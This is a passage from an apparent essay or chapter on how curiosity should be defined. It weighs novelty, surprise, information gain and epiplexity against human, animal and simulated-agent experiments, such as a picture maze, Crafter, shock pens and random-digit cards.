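The model without an intrinsic reward represents a search for money alone. It starts out optimistic, giving every disk some chance of leading to a goal:

expected prize from a disk = e × (value of all three goals) / (n + c)

Here n is how often the agent has tried the disk, e is the weight it gives in advance to each known destination, and c is roughly constant. As n grows, the expected prize shrinks, and an agent that has found nothing eventually gives up. This model described people less well than the novelty-seeking model did. In simulations, the researchers had to exclude 42% of its agents for taking far too many actions, compared with 13% of novelty-seekers and 10% of the human participants.

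This is evidence against only one kind of treasure hunt, because the model evaluates each disk by its own record. People may instead have thought of the whole region as having a small chance of a goal on every click, in which case a run of failed clicks would be only a weak reason to expect the next one to fail.

The 4-franc group is a better test, because its members had already found the best goal and knew it. They spent the least time in the random region, but some still spent a noticeable share of their time there, which money can't explain. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this behavior to scrolling through social media when one has better things to do.

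Some of these returns could have been mistakes. To make sure everyone saw the random region, the researchers set up the fourth path picture so that whichever disk a participant clicked first led there. Anyone who clicked the same disk again out of habit would have returned to the region. This group also scored lowest on the map test, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the 2-franc group, although the difference could be luck.

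However, the exclusions may hide some of the effect. The researchers removed three of the original 20 people in this group as inattentive because they had taken more than three times the group's average number of actions. If those three had been wandering among the random pictures, they were the participants most like an agent in front of a television.

I think the 4-franc group shows that some adults will explore a random region with nothing to gain from it, but 17 people are too few to show how common this is or how long it would last.

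### From what people do to what curiosity is

Even if novelty did drive these people, someone who defines curiosity as seeking information could reply that they may have been using novelty as a rule of thumb for finding information. New pictures are usually informative, but the random region was designed so that the rule would fail.

The reply predicts that if people saw all fifty pictures and learned from a trustworthy source that the region was random and contained no goal, those who wanted information should lose interest, while those who wanted novelty should still prefer the fifty rarer pictures to the six familiar ones. In the actual experiment, the researchers told people that the maze might or might not be random, so continued interest fits both accounts.

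Whether this behaviour should affect how we define curiosity depends on the definition's purpose. If "curiosity" names a human trait, then how people explore is evidence about it, and anyone proposing a definition that excludes much of that exploration needs to explain why. For a designer, the behaviour may just be a fault to avoid. Modirshanechi and colleagues call it suboptimal, since the participants could in theory have worked out the maze's structure and stopped.

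### When novelty or surprise is good enough

A rule of thumb is worth having only if it works well in most places. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues tested for this in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025) by generating mazes of 100 states with corridors and rooms. Some rooms were sinks, which are easy to enter and hard to leave. Others were sources, which have one-way exits to distant parts of the maze. In some rooms, the agent's actions had partly random results.

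The simulated agents sought one of six rewards. Three were novelty, surprisal and information gain. A fourth was empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. The fifth rewarded varied actions as well as surprising results, and the sixth favoured places that are hard to reach from elsewhere. Gruaz and colleagues judged them by three objectives:

| Objective | Best reward overall | How surprise and novelty did |
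|---|---|---|
| Finding every state | Information gain | Surprise did well, and novelty did best in mazes with a sink |
| Learning an accurate model of the maze | Information gain | Surprise did well, and novelty did badly in mazes with a source |
| Visiting all states equally often | Novelty | Surprise did worse, especially in mazes with a random room |

Seeking surprise is therefore good enough for an agent that needs to find its way around or learn how a place works. Early on, untried actions are both surprising and informative. When an agent moved at random through mazes containing every kind of room, its surprisal and information gain were correlated at 0.87 or higher while it was still learning. The problem comes later, when a surprise-seeking agent has learned the maze and settles in the random room.

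Visiting every state equally often matters when the world can change, because an agent that spends a fraction P of its time in a state returns there every 1/P steps on average. An agent that divides its time equally among 100 states returns to each about every 100 steps, but a state that gets only a thousandth of the agent's time can go 1,000 steps without a visit. When Gruaz and colleagues added a reward after 2,000 steps without telling the agents, novelty-seekers found it fastest. Information-seekers did best when the reward was there from the start, or when they learned where it was.

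Returning to familiar places looks less foolish in a world that changes, because old knowledge goes out of date and looking again can bring information. The simulated information-seekers treated their maze as fixed, but an agent that allowed for change would have a reason to go back.

How well novelty-seeking works also depends on the shape of the maze. In a maze with a sink and a single long corridor, novelty-seekers were among the best at finding every state. When the corridor branched like a tree, they were among the worst, because they sometimes chose a rarely seen place over an action they had never tried. The picture maze has one path with traps along it, a layout that favors novelty-seeking. People may have sought novelty there because it suited the task, and might do something else in a maze with many branches.

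Across 135 types of maze, an equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three objectives. But all the agents had perfect memories and planned with a full model of what they had seen. Gruaz and colleagues note that people in complex environments seem to rely mainly on habit. A different reward may be best for an agent that forgets and plans less.

### Children and adults in Crafter

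Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, turned to a richer environment. They studied adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players collect wood and stone, make tools and try to stay alive. In Lidayan and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 24 adults and 26 children played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated aim and no visible score. The researchers measured progress mainly by how many of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe, each player unlocked. They compared this with three quantities:

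- The entropy of the player's visits is high when the player has divided their time among many different states. It equals the average novelty of the states visited.
- Information gain depends on how often the player has tried an action in a given state. With natural logarithms, the first try earns ln 2, or 0.69, the second earns 0.41 and the tenth earns 0.10.
- Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the player's choice of action can carry about the next state, added up over all states.

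In the picture maze, people have less empowerment, or control, on a random picture than on a path picture. On a path picture, the three disks lead to three different places, which gives 1.6 bits of control. On a random picture, two of the disks do the same thing, so the person can only choose between leaving and taking another random picture, which gives 1 bit. Someone who wanted control would therefore have a reason to leave the random region.

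In the 2026 paper, all three quantities rose with progress in both adults and children, but entropy and empowerment tracked children's progress more closely than information gain did. A 2023 workshop version, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration*, reported a significant correlation for all three, but the 2025 preprint found none for information gain.

The preprint's formulas also favour entropy and empowerment over information gain. A player's state included what they were carrying, so making a new tool automatically created new states to visit. Progress therefore tended to raise entropy and empowerment by definition. Information gain was an average per action that fell as a player repeated things, and it ignored what the action revealed. Pressing a useless button for the first time counted as much as discovering how to make a pickaxe. This measure is closer to the novelty of an action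 than to a change in beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues similarly suggest that players could score highly by trying many actions that have no effect.

In people and in agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a useful guide at first and control a better one later. Simulations by Gruaz and colleagues fit this suggestion. Agents that sought empowerment explored badly from the start, because an agent that hasn't yet learned what its actions do in a place estimates that it has no control there, and so avoids it.

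None of this shows what the players wanted. Most of the children had played Minecraft and may have already known that wood is for making tools. Ten children talked to themselves enough for their speech to be analysed. Those who more often mentioned goals, such as needing meat, unlocked many more achievements.

The AI agents show why it is hard to infer motives from such measures. Lidayan and colleagues trained one agent to maximise the entropy of its visits and another to unlock achievements and stay alive. The agent trained for achievements ended up with higher entropy, so a child whose play has high entropy may not have been looking for variety.

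## Electric-shock pens, coin flips and the case for surprise

People gave up only time to explore the picture maze. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan found that people will also accept pain to find something out. They had students wait in a room with some novelty pens, supposedly left over from another experiment, and told them they could click the pens to kill time. Some of the pens contained a battery and gave a mildly painful electric shock.

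The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes the first version, which involved 54 students. One group saw five pens with red stickers, which would shock them, and five with green stickers, which would not. The other group saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some had batteries. Students with yellow pens clicked about five of them on average, while students with red and green pens clicked about three.

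That difference could arise simply because students who wanted to try both kinds of pen needed more clicks when the stickers didn't show which was which. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* describes a second version that addressed this by showing every student ten pens of each colour, so one red pen and one green pen were enough to try both kinds. In four minutes, the students clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green pens and 1.03 red pens.

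In a third experiment, Hsee and Ruan showed students 48 buttons that each played the sound of either running water or nails on a chalkboard. Students clicked about 39 buttons when most were marked with a question mark, and about 28 when most were labelled with their sound. The people who clicked more felt worse afterwards. Hsee and Ruan conclude that people have an inherent desire to resolve uncertainty, even when they expect the result to be unpleasant.

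### Paying for useless information

Other animals also give up rewards to find things out. Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, describes a 2019 experiment by Wang and Hayden in which rhesus monkeys gave up juice for useless information about the outcomes of gambles. They gave up more juice the closer the gamble was to 50-50, where there was most to find out.

People do much the same. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, participants gave up an average of 2.87% of their available winnings to learn a lottery's outcome early. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials to see the result of a coin-flip lottery sooner, although that result was already fixed.

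Curiosity may not be the only motive. People and animals may enjoy looking forward to a prize, so hearing good news early gives them longer to enjoy it. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops this alternative, which predicts more interest in gains than in losses. *Curiosity or savouring?* found that pattern, but in the same experiments curiosity also rose strongly with the uncertainty of the outcome, and in two of the three it rose about equally for gains and losses. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, likewise found that monkeys searched for cues about rewards both to reduce uncertainty and to see the cues that meant good news.

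These experiments show that uncertainty attracts people and monkeys, but not whether they want surprise or information, because each experiment offers equal amounts of both. A yellow pen that is equally likely to have a battery or not is like the trick coin, whose first flip gave information without noise. To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would need a pen with a fresh random chance of a shock on every click.

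*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* comes close to testing whether people seek information or surprise. Participants could give themselves four types of shock, including one of random strength, which stayed unpredictable however often they chose it. A large majority tried all four types, but they showed no clear preference for the random one. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study that let them sample the shocks beforehand. Most participants therefore seem to have been finding out what each option did rather than seeking unpredictability, although a small fraction gave themselves hundreds of shocks. The task differed from Hsee and Ruan's in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

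### Nagel's appetite for surprise

People will accept a shock to find out whether a pen has a battery, but curious people feel no constant temptation to flip coins, even though a coin flip is just as uncertain and doesn't hurt. Nagel says it is not easy to explain both behaviors.

Nagel's own theory is that curiosity aims at knowledge and works as an appetite for surprise. The argument runs as follows:

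1. The most basic way that animals learn is by correcting their prediction errors, so they gain knowledge when events violate their expectations.
2. Surprising experiences of all kinds, and not only surprising rewards, release the dopamine that is crucial to learning.
3. Surprise can therefore work as a reward in the sense used in reinforcement learning. An animal comes to favour whatever has led to surprise in the past.
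4. Since animals gain knowledge from surprising situations, an animal with this reward is in effect pursuing knowledge.

On this theory, an animal can pursue knowledge without having a concept of knowledge, because it only has to feel surprise. Nagel wants to explain behaviour that hunger and thirst do not. Rats that have gone 24 hours without food will explore fresh bedding before they eat. Octopuses touch shellfish more when they are hungry, but hunger does not change how often they touch plastic toys.

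Nagel thinks that learning is possible without curiosity. AlphaZero, a chess program rewarded only for winning, became superhuman without it, because each game soon ended in a result that showed how well the program had played. An animal finds food and mates much less often than AlphaZero finished games, so it would learn slowly if it learned only from them. An animal that also seeks surprise keeps testing its predictions. As it learns, fewer things surprise it, and its curiosity leads it to look for new surprises. Nagel argues that knowledge grows faster because these two processes work against each other.

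Schmidhuber used the white-noise screen to argue for compression progress, but Nagel thinks surprise can explain why the screen is boring. Nobody expects any particular pattern of dots, so no pattern violates an expectation. Nagel uses "surprise" in something closer to its everyday sense, in which people are surprised when something they believed turns out to be false. The word cannot mean surprisal here, because every frame of static has an enormous surprisal.

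The same answer seems to work for a coin, since nobody expects heads rather than tails. But it also applies to the pens, because a student who thinks a yellow pen is as likely to shock as not has no expectation that the result could violate. The pen should therefore be as boring as the coin.

Nagel's second answer does separate the pens from the coin flips. A reinforcement learning agent values an action by all the reward it will eventually lead to. A coin flip gives one familiar kind of observation and has no consequences. Clicking a yellow pen may give a new sensation and also shows whether that pen gives shocks. The student then expects the pen to behave the same way next time, and will be surprised if it doesn't. Broad theories create even more expectations, so they offer more chances of a surprising counterexample. In the lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), Nagel says that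 an agent rewarded for surprise will learn to forgo small, short-term surprises such as coin flips for larger ones later.

### Does long-run surprise favour the pens?

Suppose first that the reward is surprisal after all, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. The total value of flipping a fair coin for ever is then

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 bits

Ten yellow pens give 1 bit each and then nothing, so their discounted total is about 9.6 bits. The gap between the coin and the pens widens if the person looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.999, the coin is worth 1,000 bits and the pens about 10. The coin is worth more because the person can always flip it again, even though a single flip may have no consequences.

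Creating expectations doesn't help either. Suppose a student has learned that a pen is a shocker, but shockers fail on one click in a hundred. A failure then carries 6.6 bits of surprisal, far more than a coin flip. But failures are so rare that the expected surprisal of each click is only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit before the student knew anything about the pen. Information theory gives a general result: if an agent's probabilities are right, learning something never raises, on average, the surprisal it should expect later. A stronger expectation makes a failure more surprising but also rarer, and the rarity at least cancels out the extra surprise.

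Monkeys don't seem to maximise surprisal. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) let Japanese macaques choose between two buttons in an unrewarded game like hide and seek. Each button made a puppet appear, but the puppet's position was harder to predict with one button than with the other. The monkeys increasingly chose the moderately unpredictable button, whether the alternative was more or less predictable. If they had been maximising surprisal, they would have preferred the less predictable button in both cases.

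So the theory needs another measure of surprise. One candidate compares what happened with what was most likely to happen. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, describe such a measure, called residual information surprise:

residual surprise(x) = surprisal(x) − surprisal of the likeliest outcome

Their example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Every landing place has a high surprisal, but none is less likely than any other, so the residual surprise is always zero. The same is true of static and of a fair coin, which matches what Nagel says about them. The measure also supports the argument about creating expectations. A yellow pen with even odds of shocking has no residual surprise, but once a student knows that it fails to shock one time in a hundred, each click has an average residual surprise of 0.07 bits.

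However, this protects the agent only from noise in which every outcome is equally likely. If a coin lands heads 78% of the time, tails always violates an expectation, and the residual surprise continues to average 0.40 bits per flip. An agent that sought this kind of surprise would ignore a fair coin but keep watching a biased one indefinitely.

Another candidate subtracts the amount of surprisal that the agent expected:

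excess surprise(x) = surprisal(x) − H(X)

DySCOVER, the system that trained robot arms to see, used a similar comparison in part of its reward. Excess surprise averages zero on any kind of noise if the observer is calibrated, meaning the observer's probabilities match how often things happen. The table compares the measures in average bits per event.

| Event | Surprisal | Residual surprise | Excess surprise | Information gain |
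|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip of a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip of a coin known to land heads 78% of the time | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| First click of a yellow pen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip of a fair coin by someone certain that it lands heads 90% of the time | 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 0 |

Rewarding excess surprise removes the trap, but it no longer explains why the pens are attractive. A calibrated student expects 1 bit of surprisal from a yellow pen and gets 1 bit, so there is no excess. The student was ignorant about the pen but not mistaken, and excess surprise rewards only the discovery of mistakes. Learning progress likewise ends once an agent has corrected its forecasts. To explain the pens, Nagel would have to add a reward for removing ignorance, and the theory would then hardly differ from the view that curiosity seeks information.

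The last row of the table gives the best argument for surprise. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 90% of the time will gain no information from any flip, because no result can change their belief. But if the coin keeps landing tails far more often than 10% of the time, they will be surprised more than they expected, which shows that their belief is wrong. An agent can gain information only about possibilities it has already considered, so it needs some other signal that the truth is not among them.

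Wang and colleagues give the example of the discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. They argue that one observation would barely have changed physicists' beliefs about how long particles live, so physicists guided by Bayesian surprise could have dismissed it as an anomaly. That depends on which beliefs the physicists start with. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the particle is a new kind, which would live this long half the time, and that a known kind would do so one time in a million. The observation then makes the new kind 99.8% probable and yields 9.9 bits of information. Physicists guided by Bayesian surprise would miss the discovery only if they had never considered a new kind of particle, which is sometimes the case.

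### Nagel's concession about traps

Nagel accepts that a surprise-seeking program can get stuck if it can flip coins or change channels, and says that how animals avoid this is "a good question". The chapter suggests three things that may help.

Nonhuman animals usually have no easy way to produce random events, but they don't need one because they can watch leaves move in the wind. Many animals evolved in forests, where leaves are plentiful.

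People's self-awareness may stop them from dwelling on small chance events. Nagel cites a program by Haber and colleagues (2018) that models its own prediction failures and uses this to choose sequences of actions whose results it will predict badly. By itself, such a model would make the program more likely to get stuck on noise, because that is where its predictions fail most reliably. The program also needs a way to identify which failures it could correct.

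Finally, people do sometimes get stuck on noise. Nagel mentions flipping through television channels and playing pointless games that are mildly surprising. The adults who kept returning to the random region of the picture maze may be examples too, though novelty explained their choices better than surprisal did. These cases count against the claim that noise never holds human curiosity. But if surprisal were the reward, people would normally get stuck whenever they had a coin to flip, and they don't.

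### Surprise as a change in what the data explain

Wang and colleagues keep the word "surprise" but measure something quite different. Their paper, which the *INFORMS Journal on Data Science* published in August 2026, is about machines that run their own experiments by choosing an input x and observing an output y. The mutual information I(x;y) is the number of bits by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. If the machine has made n observations and then makes m more,

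mutual information surprise = estimated I(x;y) after n + m observations − estimated I(x;y) after n

The paper derives a range that this difference should stay within if the relationship between inputs and outputs hasn't changed. The machine counts as surprised only when the difference leaves that range. Wang and colleagues call a large rise "enlightenment" and a fall "frustration".

They tested the measure on a simple rule in which the output was the last digit of the input. The machine began with 100 observations of inputs between 0 and 30. When it went on to larger inputs that followed the same rule, the measure stayed within its range. The measure fell below that range when random digits replaced the outputs for the larger inputs, and also when the machine observed the same input a hundred times. Static and a dark room would therefore both register as failures to learn.

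In a simulation of changing air pollution, the change in mutual information determined where sensors sampled and which old data they discarded. This cut the error of their pollution maps by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. Discarding old data whenever total surprisal grew too large made the maps much worse.

The measure can still register noise as learning. It rose above its range when the machine spread its samples so widely that it never checked any sample against a nearby one, and Wang and colleagues treat that rise as a warning of overconfidence. In the extreme case, if every input occurs only once and the estimate treats each input separately, even random outputs look completely determined by the inputs. A screen of static could have this effect because it never repeats a frame.

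The policy needs at least two new observations before it can react, because one could be informative or an error. A single shock from a pen therefore can't count as a surprise. Wang and colleagues have in effect moved to the information side of the dispute, because they use "surprise" to mean a change in how much the machine's data explain.

### The sealed envelope

There are different kinds of information, however, and the difference matters to anyone who defines curiosity in terms of learning. Nagel describes a person who has promised not to open a sealed envelope. The envelope sits on the hall table for three days, looking the same, while the person grows more and more curious about what is inside.

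Suppose eight people are equally likely to have sent the letter. Opening the envelope gives 3 bits of information about who sent it, but it needn't help the person predict who will send the next letter, because there is no pattern in one letter. If people were curious only about learnable structure, meaning regularities they can learn to predict, nobody should be curious about the envelope.

A defender of learnable structure could reply that the letter's contents will be the same tomorrow, so whoever reads it can predict what they will find if they read it again. The yellow pens fit this reply too, while a frame of static is gone as soon as it appears. But people also give something up to learn about events that are already over. *Counterfactual curiosity* describes a game in which players inflate a balloon and earn points for each pump, but lose them if the balloon reaches a random limit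 and bursts. After each round, some players were willing to give something up to learn what the limit had been. Early in the game, this might have helped them estimate the usual range. If they still do it once they know the range, all they learn is a random number that will never matter again.

Nobody would pay to see a random number on a stranger's screen, but the player already wants to know whether it was a mistake to stop pumping when they did, and this number answers that question.

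*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* traces this definition of curiosity to Dennis Whitcomb (2010), Jane Friedman (2013) and Peter Carruthers (2018). On their view, curiosity is a state like a desire, but its content is a question, such as "where is the food?" or "who will win?", and it motivates actions that are likely to answer the question. An animal can be in this state without thinking about its own knowledge, and Carruthers believes that even bees can.

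The idea fits easily into the mathematics of information gain. Let Q stand for the possible answers to a question and X for what the agent is about to observe. Then

expected gain about Q = H(Q) − E[H(Q|X)]

In the envelope example, Q is "who sent it?", and opening the envelope gives 3 bits. A postmark that rules out four of the eight possible senders gives 1 bit. A frame of static has 10,000 bits of surprisal but gives zero bits about any question that people normally ask. A coin flip also gives zero bits unless someone has bet on it, in which case the question is "have I won?" and the flip gives 1 bit.

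Human curiosity therefore seems to be about more than learnable structure. Some questions are about general patterns, such as which foods a family of monsters likes, but others are about a single letter or a single balloon. A definition based on information gain covers both if it counts information about particular facts as well as about how the world works. It excludes static because the frames don't answer anyone's question, whether or not they contain a pattern.

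### Which questions make people curious?

The drawback of this definition is that it requires a theory of where questions come from. Someone who wondered which dots of television static would light up next would get thousands of bits of information from every frame. A defender of the definition has to either accept that this person is curious, which seems right, or explain why hardly anyone wonders about the dots.

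Carruthers answers that a question has to seem relevant to the animal's goals, interests or values. *When knowledge hurts* provides some evidence for this. People were more willing to accept pain for early news when the lottery had a higher expected value, or when its two possible prizes were further apart, although the news was useless in every case.

Nagel doubts that relevance explains enough, and asks whether the person clicking yellow pens is a "pen-fancier". An octopus has no interest in plastic toys beyond the curiosity that the theory is supposed to explain. Nagel suggests that the attraction may lie in how the situation is structured, since a yellow pen offers something anyone can easily learn. That seems a better account of the pens, but it appeals to expected learning rather than surprise.

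*The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* raises other objections to attributing questions to animals. A young rat's curiosity about a maze fades gradually as it learns its way around. But a question such as "what is near here?" is either answered or not, and a single landmark would answer it. The paper also argues that a bee is unlikely to have the general concept of "where". It proposes that signals of ignorance directly trigger actions such as approaching and sniffing. The animal finds these actions attractive and the learning that follows rewarding, so it doesn't need a question.

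The objection about degrees is not very serious, because the formula for expected gain allows for partial answers. The objection about concepts is stronger as a claim about what goes on inside a bee, but a researcher can use questions to describe what a bee's behaviour achieves without assuming that the bee has any questions. The paper accepts that the function of curiosity is to gain knowledge. It compares curiosity with hunger, whose function is to get nutrients into an animal, though the animal may want only to eat the thing in front of it.

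The question account seems too simple for wild monkeys, because they sometimes look when they have no open question to answer. *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* reports that monkeys looked into tubes for food more often when its location was ambiguous, as they should if they were asking where it was. But they also looked in 44% of trials when the location was obvious, and nearly always looked first into the tube with the food. They may have been checking, or just looking at something they wanted to eat.

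### Curiosity's aim and its signal

Nagel would accept much of this, because the theory separates the purpose of curiosity from the signal that drives it. Nagel compares curiosity to thirst. Neurons in the forebrain detect changes in the concentration of ions and make an animal want to drink, but the purpose of thirst is to keep fluid in balance throughout the body, not to produce a certain concentration in the forebrain. Similarly, Nagel says, the brain detects surprise, but the purpose of curiosity is to gain knowledge.

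This makes Nagel less opposed to information-seeking than the phrase "appetite for surprise" suggests. Both sides agree that an animal watching static doesn't get what curiosity is for. For Nagel, the trap is a case where following the signal no longer achieves the aim, as in diseases that disturb thirst, so such traps don't refute the theory.

The distinction also makes the theory harder to test, because it can explain both responses to static. If a person leaves, the aim is at work, and if the person stays, the signal has misfired. To make the theory testable, the signal must be defined exactly, and coin flips then become a problem. People have long known that coins are random and don't find them tempting, so whatever signal drives them must already discount noise that they recognise as noise. Surprisal doesn't do this. Programs do it by subtracting an estimate of the noise or comparing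 several models, and brains may have some equivalent, but such a signal would track expected learning rather than surprisal.

The envelope causes a similar difficulty for Nagel, who uses it against Carruthers. Carruthers thinks that prediction errors nearly always start curiosity, and Nagel objects that an envelope that looks the same every day produces no error. But it doesn't surprise anyone either. Nagel can reply that people anticipate being surprised when they open it, just as they might with a yellow pen. However, people can anticipate the same amount of surprisal from three coin flips, which they don't wonder about for days.

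Nagel takes curiosity to aim at knowledge, which has to be true, whereas information gain measures how far beliefs move, whether or not they move towards the truth. Suppose the letter in the envelope is a forgery, and the reader becomes certain that a friend sent it. By the formula the reader has gained 3 bits, but the belief is false. The reader may stop wondering, but if curiosity is a desire to know, that desire has not been satisfied. Nagel makes the same objection to Carruthers, who sometimes says that curiosity aims at a belief that answers the question, because a false belief can also answer it.

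## Fixed random tables, ciphers and delayed insight: where learnability misleads

Static is a problem for defining curiosity as seeking surprise, because it stays surprising but an agent can learn nothing from it. Definitions based on learning also have problems, because an agent can make steady progress where there is no pattern, or give up on a pattern that takes too much computing power or time to find.

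### A card of random digits

Suppose someone prints 1,000 random digits on a card, and an agent can look at the card as often as it likes. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so an agent that learns the whole card gains 3,322 bits. That is over a thousand times as much as it could learn about the mystery coin's bias from 100 flips. The agent also makes steady learning progress, because the digits stay the same and it can memorize them until its wrong guesses fall from nine in ten to none. But the digits have no pattern, so knowing 999 of them doesn't help with the last one.

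Compression progress seems to handle the card better, because the agent's description of its data has to include its own program. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that a neural network gains nothing overall by memorising, because each bit it adds to its weights saves only about one bit in describing the data. An agent that reads the card once therefore earns no reward. But if it reads the card ten times before noticing that the digits repeat, its record is 33,219 bits long, and storing the digits only once saves almost 29,900 bits. The agent has found a real regularity, that the card doesn't change, but it would have earned twice as much reward from a card with twice as many random digits.

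One remedy is to measure progress on data the agent has not yet seen, but the result depends on what counts as unseen. After studying the first 500 digits, the agent gets all of them right when tested on them the next day, but only about one in ten of the other 500, however long it has studied.

Testing on new digits removes the reward for memorising the card, but it would also remove the reward for learning most particular facts, such as who sent the sealed envelope. Researchers don't always want to exclude memorising. The test of Curiosity-Critic, for example, scored how well the world model had learned fixed images. The card is a counterexample to the view that curiosity aims at patterns, but not to the view that it aims at information.

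Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, offer a measure that doesn't depend on a particular learner. They argue that information is useless to an organism unless it helps to predict something, so they count only what the past reveals about the future:

predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past)

The measure gives these values for some earlier examples:

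- Static has none, because earlier frames say nothing about later ones.
- A pixel that lights up on every fourth step has 2 bits, which is what it takes to say where in the cycle the pixel is.
- The mystery coin gains half a bit each time the number of past flips doubles.
- The card, read over and over, has 3,322 bits.

Predictive information excludes the static, but it rates the card far above the rhythm.

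### Noise with a short rule

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string. If the generator is good, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the string from true randomness. Ciphers can serve as generators. One widely used numerical library produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Suppose a screen shows a million bits that such a generator made from a 128-bit seed. Somebody who knows the seed can predict every bit, but to anyone else each bit is like a fair coin flip.

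An agent with unlimited computing power could find the 128-bit seed by testing every possibility against the first few hundred bits, and could then predict the rest. The screen therefore has 128 bits of predictive information, but no real agent could use them. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need over ten trillion years to test them all.

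The screen doesn't fit neatly into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The agent is uncertain because it doesn't know the seed, which should make the uncertainty epistemic. But more data won't reduce it, which is supposed to be the mark of aleatoric uncertainty.

A defender of learnable structure can reply that what counts as learnable depends on the observer. Schmidhuber had already tied interest to a "computationally limited" observer. On this view, the agent is right to find the screen boring, even though an agent with the seed could predict it perfectly. The reply seems correct, but it means that a formula for information gain has to measure what the agent can actually learn, not what an ideal reasoner could learn from the same data.

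### Measuring structure for a limited learner

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the learner's limits into the measure itself. "Epiplexity" is short for epistemic complexity. Suppose X is a set of data and T is a limit on computing time. Among all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, let P* be the one that minimises

length of P in bits + E[−log₂ P(X)]

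The first term is the cost of writing down the program, and the second is the expected surprisal that remains when the program predicts the data. A regularity is worth including in the program only if it saves more surprisal than it costs to write down. The two terms for the best program give two measures:

epiplexity = length of P*

time-bounded entropy = E[−log₂ P*(X)]

For static, the best program gives every pixel even odds, so the epiplexity is tiny and nearly all the information is entropy. For the pixel with the rhythm, both are tiny. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity and almost as much entropy as true noise, for any learner whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. The million bits on the screen therefore count as about a million bits of noise, although their ordinary entropy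 is only 128 bits. The proof assumes that good pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

The definition doesn't settle whether the digits on the card count as structure or noise. If the data consist of many readings of the card, one program can contain all 3,322 bits from the start. Another can begin with none, record the digits during the first reading and repeat them afterwards. The first has 3,322 bits of epiplexity and the second has almost none, but their totals are nearly equal, so a few bits of overhead can decide which one is P* and therefore how the definition classifies the digits.

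Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods measures the network's loss on each new batch before training on it, subtracts the final loss, and adds up the differences. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over a million examples, the average excess is 1 bit and the estimate is a million bits. In effect, this is the total learning progress on unseen data. The estimate is low for noise, because the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, because the loss falls almost at once. A more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another, usually gives lower figures but tends to rank data in a similar order.

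One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps.

| Rule | How the networks learned | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly, then had nothing left to learn | Low | Low |
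| 30 | Made no progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept improving with more computing | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, so the simplicity of a rule doesn't show how much a limited learner can get from its results.

The change from structure to noise can also be gradual. In another test, the networks had to predict the result of only four steps of rule 30, with some of the starting cells hidden. They could learn to work out the hidden cells, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number hidden. Each additional hidden cell doubles the number of possible starting rows, so a task that a network can learn with three hidden cells may be noise to the same network with thirty.

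An experiment with chess shows why low error can be a poor sign of learning. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on games written as a list of moves followed by the final board, and another on the same games with the board first, so that it had to infer how the game had reached that position. The second model's data were harder to predict but had more epiplexity. After both models trained on new tasks, the second did about as well as the first at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

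Finzi and colleagues also compared text from the web, chess games and small photographs. The photographs contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Text had the most epiplexity, which may help explain why training on text prepares models for so many different tasks. They caution, however, that a large amount of structure does not guarantee that it will be useful for a particular task.

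### Progress that comes late

Epiplexity measures how much a learner got from its data, but a curious agent has to decide where to look before it has learned anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise this objection to most measures of interest, including compression progress, and ask whether an agent can forecast future progress from past progress.

They imagine an agent that looks for shorter descriptions of some data by trying more and more complex models. Suppose its last breakthrough came from a model of m bits, and it has since tried models of up to t bits without another. If the data come from either of two standard distributions over all possible strings, the probability of a further breakthrough is roughly

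2^−(t − m)

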